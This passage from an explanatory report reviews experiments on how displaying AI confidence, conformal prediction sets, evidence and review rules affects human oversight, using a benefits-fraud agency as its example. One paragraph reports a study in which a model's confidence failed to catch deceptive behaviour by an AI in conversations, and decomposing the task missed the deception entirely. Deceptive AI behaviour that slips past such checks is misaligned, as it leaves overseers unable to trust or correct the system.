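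There is little evidence that showing counts works better than showing percentages. Participants in the census experiment described earlier saw how many times out of ten the model was correct, but the experiment compared this only with showing no score. A related format is the quantile dot plot, which draws each equally likely outcome as a dot. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that, in a house valuation experiment by Prabhudesai and colleagues, these plots made people slow down and think more analytically.

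### Doubt in words

Kim and colleagues tested verbal expressions of doubt by asking 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants had help from a fictional AI search engine that answered four of the questions correctly. For one group, half of the AI's answers began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For another group, the phrase was impersonal, such as "It's not clear, but".

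| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| AI without doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with impersonal doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI with first-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person expressions of doubt significantly reduced agreement with the AI and raised accuracy. Impersonal ones also reduced agreement and raised accuracy, but not significantly. People without AI did about as well as the other groups, which is unsurprising given that the AI was wrong half the time.

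Unlike most experiments on displayed confidence, this one also measured whether people checked the AI's answers. In the first-person group, about 34% of answers drew on the person's own internet search when the AI expressed doubt, compared with 23% when it didn't. Participants reported their searches afterwards, so these figures are less reliable than a record of what they opened. They still suggest that an AI's expressed doubt can lead people to look for other evidence, as well as to switch answers.

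The researchers added expressions of doubt to answers at random, so they appeared equally often on right and wrong ones. Within the first-person group, these expressions raised people's accuracy from 44% to 52% when the AI was wrong and lowered it from 92% to 89% when the AI was right. If those effects held elsewhere, adding doubt at random would lower overall accuracy once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. An agency whose flags are right 88% of the time would therefore have to attach the phrase only to the flags most likely to be wrong. Even that might not be enough, because people still accepted about half of the wrong answers that came with a first-person warning.

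Verbal doubt could also become a way to avoid blame. One participant thought the AI expressed uncertainty "to absolve it of responsibility". A vendor could add "I'm not sure" to every output. This would not help officers choose what to check, but it would let the vendor point to the warning after a mistake.

### How a conformal prediction set works

A conformal prediction set lists every answer that the software can't rule out at a chosen error rate. The basic method in Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, would work like this for the benefits agency:

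1. The agency takes 99 past flags that investigators have resolved and that the software did not train on.
2. For each flag, it subtracts the software's score for the correct explanation from 1. A correct explanation that scored 0.88 gives 0.12, and one that scored 0.05 gives 0.95, so larger results mean worse misses.
3. It sorts the 99 results from smallest to largest. To cover the correct explanation 95% of the time, it takes the result in position (99 + 1) × 0.95, which is the 95th. Suppose this cut-off is 0.94.
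4. For each new flag, the software lists every explanation whose result is below 0.94, which means every explanation with a score above 0.06.

For the namesake's record, the explanations "undeclared work" (0.88) and "a mix-up between two people" (0.07) pass, while "late paperwork" and "no problem" do not. The number that pass might range from one in a clearer case to all four in a more confusing one.

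In general, with *n* resolved cases and an accepted error rate α, the cut-off is the result in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The guarantee is

P(the set contains the right answer) ≥ 1 − α.

The guarantee holds even if the scores aren't calibrated, which is an advantage over a raw percentage. But the new cases must be exchangeable with the old ones, which roughly means that both come from the same mix. If the agency starts using the software on a different kind of claimant, the guarantee no longer applies.

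The guarantee also applies only to the average over all cases. Suppose the agency has 1,000 flags, of which 900 are easy and 100 are hard. The sets could contain the right explanation for 882 of the easy ones (98%) and only 68 of the hard ones. Coverage would be 95% overall, but an officer with a hard case would have a 32% chance of not being shown the right explanation. The screen might not show whether a case was easy or hard.

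### Do the sets help people?

Cresswell and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 450 people on three tasks: recognising objects in photos shown for about a fifth of a second, naming the emotion in Reddit comments, and classifying names in Wikipedia sentences. Some people had no help, some always saw the model's three most likely answers, and some saw a conformal set. The two kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often.

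People answered more accurately with conformal sets than with lists of three answers on every task. With the Reddit comments, for example, they were right 59% of the time with the sets and 55% with the lists. The sets were shorter on average and helped most when they contained one answer. They did not consistently save time.

This is good evidence that a set of varying size is better than one of fixed size. It doesn't show that a set is better than a percentage, because nobody in the trial saw a percentage for each answer. The model's first choice was right on 67% of the Reddit comments, which is more than people with the sets got right.

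A larger trial had more mixed results. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, asked 600 people to label photos from 1,000 possible categories. Some people saw the model's top answer or top ten answers with confidence scores, while others saw a conformal set without scores. Many of the photos had heavy blur, frost or snow added, which made the model less reliable.

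| Altered photos | No AI | Top answer | Top ten answers | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, with shorter sets (30 labels on average) | 24% | 17% | 36% | 45% |
| Hard, with longer sets (91 labels on average) | 52% | 41% | 30% | 51% |

On altered photos that were easy for the model, people were least accurate with conformal sets, at 80% compared with 90% when they saw only the top answer. On the hard photos, where the model's top answer was nearly always wrong, they were more accurate with conformal sets than with the other two displays. But they did just as well without AI on the photos with the longest sets, where a list as long as 91 labels mostly shows the model's uncertainty.

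People also overlooked right answers they were shown. In the conformal group, the set had contained the right label for 60% of the wrong responses to unaltered photos. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* reports that the sets it tested reliably included the true class of cervical cell but often added unlikely ones, which a clinician would have to spend time ruling out.

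For the flagged claim, the set helps by listing the mix-up as a possible explanation, so the officer knows what to ask the employer. But the officer can't tell whether the software gave the two explanations 0.88 and 0.07 or 0.50 and 0.45, and the phone call is worth £60 in the first case and £250 in the second. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues more generally that the best way to use a set is "underdefined". Showing calibrated scores with the set would show the officer which case applies, though neither trial tested that combination.

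### Judging before seeing the output

Another option is to make operators commit to an answer before they see the software's. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and other steps designed to make people think, which they called cognitive forcing. These steps reduced overreliance compared with giving people the AI's answer and an explanation. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so those designs would be hard to introduce in a busy office.

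The main risk is that people then cling to their own answer. In a separate experiment, Cohen and colleagues had 27 people solve visual puzzles in three stages and told them the AI had been right about 76% of the time.

| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the AI's answer | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After seeing its answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After seeing an explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

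People would have done much better if they had accepted most of the AI's answers. The more confident they were at the start, the less likely they were to switch when the AI disagreed. The explanation then made them more confident but no more accurate. An officer who had gone through the same three stages might sincerely tell an inquiry that they had considered the case carefully and felt confident.

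Helping people judge their own ability may reduce this problem. In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) tested several ways to do so. People's confidence became more accurate when they were asked to consider why they might be wrong, and when they were given feedback on how well their confidence matched their results. In a later experiment with AI advice, calibrating people's confidence led them to reject fewer right answers and perform better, but they did not accept fewer wrong ones. Calibration therefore complements judging first, which mainly addresses the acceptance of wrong answers.

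In the benefits agency, it would be difficult for officers to judge a claim before seeing the software's output, because the flag is the reason they open the file. The agency could mix unflagged claims into the queue and reveal the flag only after the officer had recorded a view, but an officer with 200 files a day who spent five minutes on each before seeing the output would need more than 16 hours. Judging first is more practical for a small random sample, or for decisions with very serious consequences.

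Hiding the ranking or shuffling the list is a weaker version of the same idea, since the operator sees the candidates but not which one the software ranked highest. This also has a drawback, as fingerprint examiners missed more true matches when researchers shuffled some of their lists. Hiding the order may be more useful for very short lists, where the operator will look at every candidate anyway.

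### Evidence on the same screen

None of these formats corrects a bad record. The officer reviewing the flagged claim needs to see that the software matched the employment record by name alone, and should ideally have a second source that could contradict the record.

People look at evidence if it is easy to reach. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people review an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims, such as whether a wind turbine ever produces as much energy as it took to build, and decide whether to use each verdict or do more research. For each claim, two evidence documents were one click away on the same screen. About 64% of people opened both documents for every claim, and three people opened none. In earlier studies where the AI linked to outside sources, people clicked on them 10% to 28% of the time.

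Explanations seem to have replaced some of this checking. Of the people who saw only a verdict and a certainty percentage, 83% opened every document, compared with about 56% of those who also saw a written explanation. The explanations did not significantly change how often people used the AI's verdict. But *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that people followed an AI's predictions more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone. An agency that adds explanations should therefore measure whether officers still open the files.

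People who opened the evidence were still influenced by the displayed certainty. They used 63% of the high-certainty verdicts and 47% of the low-certainty ones, although the researchers had chosen the claims so that both kinds were right equally often. They also used 36% of the wrong verdicts and declined 27% of the right ones. Declining took little effort, since nobody had to do the extra research. The experiment had no group without evidence, so we can't tell how many mistakes the documents prevented.

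The researchers had removed the names of the sources, so people also tried to guess how trustworthy the documents were, and some treated statistics as a sign of reliability. This suggests that a screen should show where each record came from, when someone last confirmed it and what the match relied on. For the flagged claim, it might read "Employment record, last confirmed 2019, matched by name only".

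Displaying the age of data is mostly an untested proposal. Commanders reportedly bypassed warnings about the age of data before the Minab strike. The agency would do better to reserve such warnings for records whose age or weak match makes an error much more likely.

### Should people see only the low-confidence cases?

A popular rule is to let the software decide cases with high confidence scores and send the rest to people. This saves time and fits the checking rule, provided that the scores identify the errors and people can correct them.

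Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested the rule on questions that ranged from general knowledge and long documents to spotting deceptive behaviour by an AI. On the 952 questions used for the main comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was right 69% of the time and a majority vote of lay participants was right 50% of the time. The best version of the routing rule was right 69.3% of the time, an improvement of 0.4 percentage points over GPT-5-mini alone that could easily be due to chance.

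The rule could help only a little, because people were right and the AI wrong on only 9% of questions. On the 122 questions where the AI was least confident, it was wrong on 76 (62%), about twice its overall error rate, so low confidence was a useful sign of error. But individual participants were right on only 28% of these questions, compared with 38% for the AI, so sending them to a person usually replaced one unreliable answer with another.

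Next, the researchers showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. People's accuracy rose to 38%, about the same as the AI's.

| The AI's own answer | Number of questions | Change in people's accuracy after seeing its top two |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 46 | +17.4 points |
| Wrong | 76 | +5.3 points (not significant) |

People improved mostly by adopting the AI's correct answers. They also tended to fixate on its first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct. Showing the two in random order might reduce this, but it would hide which answer the AI rated more likely.

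The rule also does not send the AI's confident mistakes for review. The AI made nearly 300 errors on the 952 questions, and roughly 220 of those errors were outside the 122 questions it was least sure about. On the deception questions, its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, so a rule that relied on it would have chosen which of them to review more or less at random.

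Xu and colleagues also tried sending people only the uncertain parts of a question. For the flagged claim, the software might have high confidence that the wages exist but low confidence about whose they are, and would send the officer only the second question. This method helped on some tasks, such as answering questions about long texts, but failed completely at detecting deception. The model had divided up the topic of the conversation, such as gardening advice, and included no question about whether the AI in it was behaving suspiciously. An officer who received only the software's questions could miss a problem in the same way.

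The participants were not experts, and a specialist might correct many more of the errors. Results with another task, the visual puzzles, were also more encouraging. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy would have been 69.5% if the AI's answer had been used whenever its top two probabilities were far apart, and the person's answer otherwise. The people's answers were 60.5% accurate and the AI's 60%. The calculation was made after the experiment, from the answers of just 20 people, so the rule needs a proper test.

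At the benefits agency, the rule makes sense because a phone call provides new information. Calling about 100 flags scored 0.88 would cost £2,000 and prevent about six wrong decisions worth £6,000. The agency should also send officers a random sample of high-scoring flags, since the rule alone would never reveal mistakes among them.

### Planted errors and compulsory checks

An agency can measure how well its officers check flags by planting errors in their queues. Suppose it creates 100 deliberately wrong flags, mixes them with real ones over several months, and officers catch 30. The agency can then estimate that officers catch about 30% of errors, give or take nine percentage points, instead of the 50% it had assumed. The namesake flag would be a good model for a planted error, because an officer can catch it only by looking beyond the original record.

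Planted errors might also keep officers alert. People make more automation bias errors when a system is consistently accurate, and planted errors would make it seem less so. But officers who expect planted errors may start rejecting good flags, so the agency should also count those rejections. It would need to cancel every planted flag before it affected a real claimant. The experiments on automation bias planted errors to measure people's checking, not to improve it, so any lasting benefit is speculative. But the fingerprint researchers showed that altered cases can pass through normal casework without examiners knowing which cases were altered.

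A compulsory check goes further by blocking approval until the officer has done something specific. Its effect depends heavily on what the officer has to do. Adding the word "Verify" to messages had no effect in the cockpit experiments, and a box marked "I have reviewed this file" would probably do no better. A check would be harder to fake if the officer had to enter the employment dates the employer gave over the phone. In the namesake's case, the employer would have no matching employee, or one with a different date of birth.

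The phone call would be worth only £5 for a flag scored 0.99, so requiring one for every flag would waste most of the agency's money. The agency could require the call only when the score is below 0.96 or when stopping the payments would do unusual harm. It would also have to decide who can waive the call, which would not really be compulsory if a manager with a backlog could waive it for hundreds of files at once.

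Jurors blamed a radiologist less after a second review, so an organisation could make reviews compulsory because they look good in court. It could test whether the reviews also catch mistakes by planting errors.

### Records for the next inquiry

After a wrong decision, an inquiry needs to know what the operator saw and could have done. Suppose the officer approved the namesake flag after 20 seconds. The agency's log might look like this:

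| What the agency records | Entry for the flag | What an inquiry could learn |
|---|---|---|
| The display | "Undeclared work: 88%", with no date on the employment record | Whether the officer had any warning |
| The threshold | 0.80, set by the head of fraud in June | Who accepted the expected number of errors |
| Time and workload | File open for 20 seconds, 200 flags assigned that day | Whether the officer had a realistic chance to check |
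| Reason for agreeing | "Wages in employment record" | Whether the officer used anything besides the software's own source |

The second and third entries matter for fairness. A log with only the officer's name and the 20 seconds would make the officer look careless. Adding the workload and the threshold would give readers reason to question managers too.

Time alone is a poor measure of scrutiny. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people without AI spent less time per question than people with it (1.6 minutes compared with 2.1) and got more answers right. An officer can also leave a file open without reading it. Recording which documents the officer opened and whether they contacted anyone would be more informative. If managers used the log to rank officers by speed, it could make checking worse.

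Asking operators for a reason only when they disagree, as Kentucky did with its judges, makes agreeing easier. Asking for one in both cases would remove that difference, but at 30 seconds each, 200 reasons would take an officer 100 minutes a day, and many would soon be little more than "agree with system". The agency could instead ask for reasons on a random tenth of flags, which would take ten minutes a day, and require each reason to include a fact from outside the flag.

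Logging of this kind is still a proposal. The earlier experiments on accountability give some reason for optimism, but they did not test a written log. An agency could test one by randomly assigning half its officers to log their reasons for agreeing and planting the same known errors in both groups' queues. It could then compare how many errors each group caught, how many correct flags each rejected and how long each took.
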